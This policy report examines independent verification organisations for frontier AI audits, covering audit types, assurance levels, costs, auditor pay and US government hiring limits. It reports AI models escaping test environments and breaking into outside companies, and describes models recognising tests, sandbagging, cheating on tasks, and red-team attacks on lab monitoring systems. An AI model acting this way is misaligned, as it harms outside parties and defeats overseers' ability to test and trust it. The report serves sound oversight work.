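# Independent verification organisations for frontier AI audits, and the difficulty of recruiting auditors into government

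## What a frontier AI audit is and the argument for private verifiers

A frontier AI audit is an outside check on an AI company's claims, such as the claim that its newest model is safe to release. People who do not work for the company examine its models, records and safety practices, including unpublished material, and compare what they find with a standard. Few outsiders can otherwise check these claims, because the evidence is on the company's own computers and few people have the skills to interpret it. Some governments already test models themselves, but a growing number of researchers, companies and legislators favour using independent verification organisations (IVOs) instead. These are bodies outside both government and the AI companies, licensed by a government to assess AI developers or their systems. Much of the case for IVOs rests on the claim that the state cannot recruit the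 people who could do this work and a private body can.

Demand for outside checks rose in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. By their own account, this is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security staff had also noticed something wrong. The heads of leading AI companies later committed to independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public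 Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier systems by capability, as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

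An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. An audit checks a developer's safety and security claims and practices against a standard, and may include evaluations. Certification is a formal statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that a developer or a system has met a standard. An audit report can be long and full of reservations, but a certificate is either granted or refused, which makes it easy to attach legal or commercial consequences to it. For example, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

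Suppose a developer's published safety plan promises that if a model proves able to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, the company will restrict who can use it and tighten the security around it before release. An outsider could do three different jobs here.

An outsider can test the model by setting up a simulated computer network, letting the model attack it, and recording how far it gets. This measures the model's performance under those conditions but doesn't show how the company behaves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that such results are very hard to carry over to other settings.

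A compliance audit checks whether the company did what it promised. An outside auditor reads test logs and release approvals, checks who actually had access to the model and when, and interviews staff. The auditor might find that the company ran a promised hacking test a week after release, or ran it on time but ignored the result.

In an adequacy assessment, auditors judge whether the risk would be acceptably low if the company followed its plan fully. The plan's threshold might be too high, its restrictions on users might be easy to get around, or it might not cover what the company's own staff do with the model before release. A company can follow a plan that requires very little, or break its plan with a model that turns out to be harmless.

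American state law has so far focused on making AI developers publish plans. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the White House, points out in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the California and New York laws let developers decide what the plans contain and include no mechanism for checking that they follow them. He compares this to a world in which public companies must publish their accounts but nobody audits them. As an example, he cites the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Within 24 hours, The Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged on social media that OpenAI had broken its own published policy and therefore California law. Ball takes no side on the allegation, but objects that no trusted body existed to settle it, so people argued about it online.

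Ball considers the missing compliance check a worse defect than the missing requirements, because he doubts that officials could write good requirements yet. Freedman and Hadfield, who also advocate IVOs, want an adequacy assessment, in which these bodies would judge whether companies' safety frameworks "actually keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, from June 2026, Ball accepts as a legitimate criticism that the bodies he proposes might at first only hold a laboratory to its own plan. He replies that nobody yet knows what an excellent plan looks like, that the leading laboratories are best placed to write a good one, and that auditors working closely with them could converge on better standards within a few years. Supporters of "independent verification" can therefore have different jobs in mind. The difference affects staffing, because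 checking whether a test took place before a release date takes much less AI expertise than deciding whether it was the right test.

Judging adequacy also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, which technical skill alone cannot settle. Fathom, whose chief executive is Andrew Freedman, is the non-profit that has done most to promote IVOs. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, government makes this decision by setting the outcomes it wants, and verifiers work out technical criteria for meeting them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, likewise say that verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. The two tasks may not separate cleanly in practice, because if government asks only that the risk of a major cyberattack be kept "low",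 whoever sets the pass mark still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues call all three jobs frontier AI auditing. Their auditor verifies the company's claims and assesses its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. They do not think the upper two levels are technically possible yet. They place the best existing work at level one, including a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Auditing that fully met their definition did not exist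 at the end of 2025.

People in this field also disagree about what an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before it reaches any customer and a failure may lie in the company's decisions rather than its software. Ball agrees, and adds that individual models are a poor basis for legal rules when developers produce many of them and may soon alter them daily. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular service in a particular use. If the same model screened job applicants in one office and drafted emails in another, they think only the screening might need a verifier. A finding about one version would need review when the next version arrived. They also think that concentrating on frontier developers and catastrophic risk neglects the organisations that use AI and the people it affects. This is a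 serious objection to the scope of most IVO proposals, but it has less bearing on whether a government could staff the audits those proposals cover.

### Who could do the checking

Government institutes are one candidate for auditing frontier AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test frontier models before release. Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio (for biological risks) test models under agreements with the developers. Accounting and consulting firms have long experience of examining other companies, and Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Licensed private verifiers, which are independent verification organisations (IVOs) in the strict sense, are only now being set up under new US state laws.

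An IVO is a legal status more than a kind of organisation. A non-profit evaluator or a consulting firm could apply for the licence, and Kalkar and colleagues expect applicants to range from established firms to individual consultancies. Licensing adds a public authority, the licensing office, which decides who qualifies and can revoke the status.

### The argument in premises

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical piece, traces the idea of private verifiers to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Ball's "private governance" is a version of this, which Fathom has taken to legislators under the name of IVOs. Ball has been affiliated with Fathom and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the June essay. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including staff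 of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would be natural candidates to carry out audits. Much of the literature in favour of private verifiers therefore comes from people close to the prospective verifiers or to the companies they would verify, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Ball's June essay states the recruitment part of the argument most clearly. He writes that the auditors would have to be "extreme technical experts", and that it would help to offer them "salaries far outside of government pay schedules" and quick access to large amounts of computing power. In many cases, he adds, the law forbids agencies to move with that speed and flexibility. The full argument, including the steps that he and others leave implicit, is as follows.

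1. Auditing a frontier developer takes scarce experts, a great deal of computing power and access to the inside of the company.
2. Public agencies cannot recruit those experts under the rules that govern their hiring and pay.
3. A private body can recruit them, because it can offer lab-competitive pay: total pay, equity included, high enough to attract people who could work at a frontier developer.
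4. A licence that the state grants and can revoke will keep such a body independent and competent.

Therefore the state should license private verifiers and not audit frontier developers directly.

Advocates of private verifiers also give reasons unrelated to pay, which would still apply if a government solved its hiring problem. Ball expects foreign governments to trust a private body more readily than a US government agency, and worries that a single central regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid concentrating oversight of AI in one institution. In the September 2026 essay *send them in*, Leicht considers it too intrusive for government officials to sit permanently inside private companies.

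Whether audits need scarce experts, computing power and access should be judged from the record of evaluations so far, including how many specialists they took and for how long, how much computing they used, and what the developers let the evaluators see. Figures on who holds these resources are easier to find. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. These figures make scarcity plausible but don't show how many people an audit needs, and an auditor may need only a small fraction of the resources it takes to build a model.

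The claim that agencies cannot recruit can be tested against their hiring rules, including pay ceilings, delays and exemptions, and against the experience of agencies that have tried. Brundage and colleagues say that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise at scale, but they give no staffing figures. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ball granted that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can get in the way, but he did not count recruitment among the problems peculiar to government, because the British and American institutes had by most accounts staffed themselves well. By February 2026 he had changed his position, citing government's struggles with expert recruitment in Hyperdimensional as a reason to keep verifiers private. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. An agency might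 also lack experts for reasons other than pay rules. Ball reports in his June essay that senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him.

Whether private bodies can do better than government depends on their pay, headcount, staff turnover and sources of funding. Leicht says that third-party organisations "can hire and scale quickly", but he also writes that they do not yet amount to an ecosystem and that METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job. Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He and Hadfield argue that the field does not lack technical talent, because evaluators, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of it. That supports the claim that private bodies can recruit, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts are so scarce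 that only exceptional pay will attract them.

Licensing has hardly been tested as a way to keep AI verifiers honest, since the American laws that create such licences date from 2026. For now, the evidence has to come from other industries in which private firms check companies under public supervision. Ball prefers the comparison with financial audits, while Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, prefers the one with credit-rating agencies. Those agencies had government recognition and still gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008, because the banks that paid them could take their business elsewhere. There is already a similar worry about AI evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.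 Offering salaries that compete with the labs' makes this worry more pressing, because a verifier then needs a large and steady income, and the developers are the most obvious source of it.

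## The experts, computing power and access that an audit needs

Auditing a new frontier model involves several kinds of work, and only some of it needs people whom an AI company would compete to hire. The developer described earlier promised to restrict any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Suppose it has a new model nearly ready for release and has agreed to an outside audit.

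### One audit, step by step

The auditor first decides which models, risks and parts of the company to examine. This takes almost no computing power, but it requires someone who knows how AI companies work and a full list of what the developer is running, including unfinished versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Without that list, an auditor can truthfully report that the flagship model is well controlled and still miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness". METR tried to avoid it in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes repeated checks of a whole company as much more promising than checks of a single model at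 its launch, at least for the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions.

A compliance audit draws on test logs, release approvals, staff interviews and reports of past incidents. An experienced financial auditor or safety inspector could do much of this work, with help from someone who knows enough machine learning to notice when a log looks wrong. Getting access is harder than finding people with these skills. An auditor who sees only the written policy learns what staff are supposed to do, and has to trust that they do it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, though they still came from OpenAI itself. With deeper access, an auditor could rerun a sample of the company's tests and compare the results.

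The auditor then has to build tests of its own. Hacking tests need security specialists who can design a network with realistic weaknesses, and software engineers who can make it run reliably many times over, while tests for biological risks would need biologists. METR's four-company study used six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from breaking into METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The developer has to agree not to train its models on the auditor's questions, or the next audit will measure what the models have memorised.

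Tests also have to look real to the model. In a November 2026 METR note, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test, so a carelessly built test can produce a reassuring result that is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

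If the model then fails to break into the simulated network, it may lack the ability, or the auditor may have used it badly. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, means trying different instructions, giving the model software tools, allowing it more time and more attempts, and sometimes training it further on the task. When elicitation is weak, the auditor usually ends up declaring a dangerous model safe. Frontier research experience probably matters most in this work, because the auditor has to guess what a skilled and well-funded attacker could get out of the same model. Elicitation also tends to use the most computing power, since every variation means another batch of runs. The auditor also needs a version of the model without its safeguards, because the public version's refusal to write attack code is little evidence of what someone could do after stealing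 the model or getting round the refusals. Some models may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging, and detecting this can require examining the model's internal workings.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do, so somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. METR found that agents in its tests had sometimes cheated on long tasks they appeared to have completed. For GPT-5, it had another AI system read the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This requires access to the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and people who can tell a real solution from a trick. Using AI to do the reading saves labour but adds to computing costs, and researchers still have to check its judgements.

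If the model turns out to be a capable hacker, the auditor has to judge whether the promised restrictions would hold. This takes people who are good at attacking systems. They need to switch safeguards on and off to see which one stopped an attack, and to test controls on internal use, they need to work on the company's own systems. The work doesn't necessarily take many people. METR's *Updates* page records that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Investigating incidents takes another skill, and METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* seeks people to do this from inside the laboratories.

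Finally, the auditor reports what it examined, what it could not examine, how confident it is and why. For this it mainly needs the right to publish. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, METR gave each company a private report as part of that work. The companies could approve which unpublished evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft, send the full report to its board, and give the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Without rules like these, a company could publish the favourable findings and leave out the limits on the auditor's access, and outsiders could not tell.

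Audits do need unusual experts, but much more for building tests, elicitation, reading transcripts and attacking safeguards than for the document work. The number of experts also depends on the audit's scope. Jefferson Public Radio describes guidelines for policymakers, written by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, that call for specialists in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, as well as a look at incentives inside the company. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialist subcontractors for parts of it.

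### What each assurance level allows an auditor to conclude

The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade the audit, not the company's safety, so a high-level audit could in principle conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor. Higher levels take more time and deeper access. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine all of the model's internals, and "grey-box" access lies in between.

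| Level | Time | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
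| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
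| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware and sites, tamper-evident records, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give these cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommend level one now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and level two as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought level two could become feasible by the middle of the year if auditors and developers agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. Level three might follow in early 2027 and level four in late 2027, but only with large investments that had to begin soon. They intend level four partly for treaties between parties that would not trust each other's claims,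 such as an agreement between the United States and China.

In the example, a level-one auditor could say that the developer's model did not do well at hacking in a few weeks of tests. A level-two auditor could add that the company had run its promised tests before release and acted on them, and that the model on sale was the one tested. Neither auditor could rule out a second, more dangerous model that the company hadn't disclosed. A customer or legislator would therefore learn very little from an "audited" label that doesn't give the level.

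METR's four-company study falls between the first two levels. It looked beyond a single system and used a lot of unpublished information, and METR calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. But it relied partly on companies' statements about how they had trained their models and set up their monitoring, and a level two audit is supposed to rely mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly.

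Most evaluators get far less access than this. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most had only the access an ordinary user has, while a select few received early or privileged access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model and demand very fast results. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that results are even less certain when an audit covers a whole product, or many AI agents working together, instead of a single model, because more things can vary between runs.

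### Who controls the computing power

An auditor can draw on three sources of computing power, and the difference between them matters more for independence than the total amount.

Query credits let an auditor send requests to a model that runs on the developer's machines, as a paying customer would. They are enough for much of the testing described above, and developers often give them away. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for use. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes frontier auditing. Such gifts can be modest. In March 2026, OpenAI donated access to ChatGPT Pro and a coding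 tool to MATS, a research charity, whose *Financial Transparency* page values the donation at $120,000.

The developer decides how many credits to give, how fast the auditor may use them, and whether to renew them. A speed limit combined with a short deadline can restrict an audit as effectively as a refusal, because the auditor runs out of time before it can use all its credits. In an undated fundraising appeal for METR, Elizabeth Barnes lists free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. A law could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to provide free access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing.

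White-box tests need the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Companies rarely let these leave their own systems, so the tests usually have to run on the developer's machines. The developer then controls the hardware, the software and the schedule, and could watch the auditor's tests as they run. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried one such system on specialised Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

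An auditor fully controls only the hardware it owns or rents. It can use that hardware to host simulated networks, store transcripts and run models whose weights are public, but it can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. Buying more hardware doesn't remove this dependence on the developer, whether the auditor is a government agency or a private body.

The computing an audit needs costs little compared with what frontier developers spend. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received a $600,000 grant for its computing budget from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026, according to its *Funders* page. Auditors can also share software. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale on rented machines, and at least one government unit uses it. Private companies' hold on most of the world's AI computing power is therefore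 weak evidence that a public agency could not audit them. An agency short of money could still struggle to pay for elicitation, but permission to use the developer's systems is harder to get than funding, and higher salaries will not secure it.

An auditor that can query several companies' unreleased models is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, though the key worked only for public models. Attackers later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Auditors therefore need their own security staff, whom technology companies also pay well.

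### How many people do this work, and what they earn

The specialist organisations are small. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR, the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff over two years (Kahn, 2026). It calls itself a think tank and plans some pilot audits, but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. Together, the three would employ fewer than 100 people, fewer than the technical staff of the UK AISI alone.

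These numbers understate the supply because they leave out the cybersecurity and accounting firms that could do parts of an audit. Brundage told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a security-testing firm and an AI safety non-profit, and perhaps an academic. In their paper, he and his colleagues suggest drawing on universities, where graduate students and professors have many of the technical skills and could use the income. They argue that without universities it might be hard to build a large pool of disinterested auditors quickly. Fewer people have recent frontier experience, and many of them hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and his colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let them do limited technical work on it if they disclose the stake.

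Money for evaluators has grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC reports, from METR's tax filing, that its contributions totalled $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments may cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the increase is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. METR's funders include the UK AISI, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance, so governments already buy some of this expertise without hiring the experts.

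METR's account supports the claim that pay matters. Barnes writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. She describes growing the research team as the central constraint on METR's work, and says fundraising limits recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies is "skyrocketing". Kahn likewise reports that the few people with the right mix of technical and governance knowledge often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

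METR advertised a salary of $158,000 to $276,000 on a job page copied in April 2025. In an August 2026 copy of its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listing, the range was $286,000 to $503,000, about 80 per cent more at both ends. The two jobs may differ in seniority, so some of the difference may not be a rise in pay. The range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing covers base salary only, and METR says there that it would consider paying exceptional researchers much more.

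A non-profit can compete on salary if its donors are generous enough. Equity is harder to match, because a non-profit has none to offer and a stake in a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the salary. Some of METR's staff therefore presumably earn less than they could elsewhere and have chosen the work for other reasons. METR reported strong interest from candidates in the first half of 2026 and hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, so matching the laboratories' pay doesn't seem necessary to build a capable team of a few dozen. It may be necessary for a team several times that size, once the people willing to take a pay cut have already joined.

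### What a team of 30 would cost

The cost of an audit organisation depends mostly on how much it pays its staff. As a rough estimate, 30 technical staff on non-profit pay would cost about $11.8 million a year, if each earned $394,500, the midpoint of METR's 2026 range. Adding $600,000 for computing, the amount Epoch AI received, brings the total to about $12.4 million, assuming that developers also provide free queries.

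Pay that competes with the labs is harder to express as one number, because the value of equity depends on when an employee joined and what the shares are later worth. The other two columns therefore assume total pay of $1 million and $2 million per person. These are round figures chosen for illustration, not reported averages.

| | Non-profit pay | $1 million a head | $2 million a head |
|---|---|---|---|
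| Pay for 30 people | $11.8m | $30.0m | $60.0m |
| Computing | $0.6m | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Total per year | $12.4m | $30.6m | $60.6m |
| Years that $71m would last | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Audits needed per year at $1m each | 13 | 31 | 61 |

The budget leaves out benefits, offices and security. AVERI's plan covers all costs, so it can be used to check the first column. It budgets $13 million for 14 people over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year, so 30 people would cost $13.9 million a year. If computing cost ten times as much, it would add $5.4 million to each column, which would not greatly change the comparison between them.

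A national government or the AI industry could afford even the most expensive version, but it is much less clear that audit fees could pay for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a starting price of $1 million for a level-two audit. At non-profit pay, that covers about two and a half years of one expert's time, enough for a small team to work for several months. If each expert costs $1 million a year, it covers one year of one expert's time. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a verifier that matched laboratory pay would have to charge each of them several times $1 million per audit, audit each of them many times a year, or get most of its money elsewhere.

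## How government hiring rules limit recruitment

CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $10 million a year. A team of 30 technical staff on METR's pay would cost about $11.8 million, so CAISI could not afford one even if the law let it pay those salaries. Its budget has not grown since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Both the budget and the hiring rules therefore limit whom CAISI can hire, and it is easy to blame the rules for problems that the budget causes.

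### CAISI's staff and leaders

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

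NIST's recruitment pages give no headcount, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny". Its $10 million budget would pay about 50 people at the top ordinary federal salary of $197,200, with nothing left for benefits, computing or travel. The centre probably has far fewer people on its payroll, although people on loan from other bodies may add to its staff.

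In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* sought software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in hacking and biology for federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, but none was hiring. The only opening was a research fellowship in applied systems, with two application rounds a year. NIST gives no reason, so the teams may be full, the money may have run out, or officials may have held back recruitment.

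CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, the former laboratory researcher whose dismissal Ball described, lost the post after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), however, reports that Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the Commerce Department chose someone else, and that a department official said only that it had decided on a different direction.

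That someone else was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI still had no permanent director, more of its staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the agency more money.

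### The pay ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each, plus a supplement for expensive cities. By law, grade pay plus the supplement may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, lists level IV at $197,200 in its *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Because of this limit, the top three steps of the highest grade all pay exactly $197,200 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pay table for Dallas, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026).

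NIST has its own pay system, which replaces the grades with a few broad bands. A manager can start a strong recruit high in a band without working through the steps, which helps recruit people early in their careers. This makes no difference at the top of the pay scale, because NIST's bands have the same $197,200 cap.

The pay ceiling is most restrictive in San Francisco, where CAISI has an office close to the companies it tests. NIST's *2026 sf pay chart* (2026) lists a supplement of 46.34 per cent of basic pay there, compared with 33.94 per cent for the Washington area in NIST's *2026 dcb pay chart* (2026). An employee therefore reaches the ceiling at a basic salary of about $134,800 in San Francisco and $147,200 in Washington. Above $147,200, employees in both cities receive the same pay, although San Francisco is more expensive to live in.

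A small class of senior scientific posts pays more. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists a range of $151,661 to $209,600, or up to $228,000 in agencies whose appraisal system for such staff is certified by OPM. According to a notice in the Federal Register, bonuses can raise total pay in certified agencies further, up to the vice president's salary.

These rates are all far below market pay. The lowest salary in METR's August 2026 advertisement was $286,000, more than the $253,100 that a cabinet secretary earns on level I of the Executive Schedule. The midpoint of METR's range is twice the ordinary federal ceiling. The gap between federal and AI laboratory pay is even wider because laboratories also offer equity.

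### From application to first day

Federal hiring usually begins with a job description, which personnel staff classify and advertise. Applicants then send a CV and often answer a questionnaire in which they rate their own skills. Personnel staff screen the answers, rank the candidates, apply the legal preference for military veterans and send a shortlist to the manager. Interviews follow, then a provisional offer, background and ethics checks, and a final offer.

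The screening is poorly suited to AI research. Someone who has spent three years uncovering hidden abilities in language models may not use the phrases in the job description, and a modest expert will rate herself below a confident beginner. LawAI, a legal research institute, found in its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge such people quickly. CAISI should have less trouble with this than most agencies because its own researchers can interview candidates, but only those who pass the screening.

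The report is about finding experts fast in a national emergency, so its standard for speed is stricter than routine recruitment requires. Still, its figures show that even the quicker hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Fall was director for only three months, so a candidate who applied on his first day might not have started until after he left.

Security clearance can take longer. LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify people or discourage them from applying, which LawAI expects to matter particularly in Silicon Valley. Some CAISI jobs may not involve secrets, but the centre evaluates models for national security purposes and works closely with the intelligence agencies, so a recruit without clearance could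 do only part of the work.

Every CAISI employee must also be an American citizen. A large share of the AI experts in the United States are not citizens, and higher pay or faster hiring would not make them eligible. A private verifier could employ them, although it would still need citizens with security clearances for any classified tests.

Federal jobs used to offer security in exchange for lower pay. Agencies can easily dismiss new employees during their probationary period, and term posts expire. A president can also freeze hiring, as Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025. A researcher at an AI lab would be giving up a well-paid job and unvested shares for a post that might end before those shares would have vested.

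### Shares in AI companies

Conflict-of-interest law restricts AI researchers more often than most recruits because many of them own shares in the companies they would be testing. The main provision, section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids executive-branch employees to take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances or those of their spouse or minor children. A safety test of a company's new model could easily affect the value of the company's shares, so a shareholder could not work on it.

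She can comply by stepping aside from those matters, getting a waiver, or selling her holdings. Stepping aside works for an official who rarely deals with the company, but CAISI mainly tests models from a handful of developers, and an employee who could not work on one developer's models would be much less useful. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, but this doesn't help someone whose wealth is in an unlisted company.

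Recruits may struggle to sell shares in private companies, which often restrict when staff may sell and to whom. A government ethics office can issue a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax on the gain if the seller reinvests in government bonds or diversified funds. The certificate does not help the seller find a buyer or compensate for any later growth in the shares. LawAI lists stock options, restricted stock and profit participation units among the interests that cause trouble, and says selling them is especially unappealing for a short period of service.

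A separate impartiality rule normally bars new officials for a year from working on matters involving a former employer, unless an ethics officer decides otherwise. The rule applies even if they have sold their shares in that employer. Recent employees of a laboratory, who best understand how it trains its models, therefore usually cannot examine it when they first join government.

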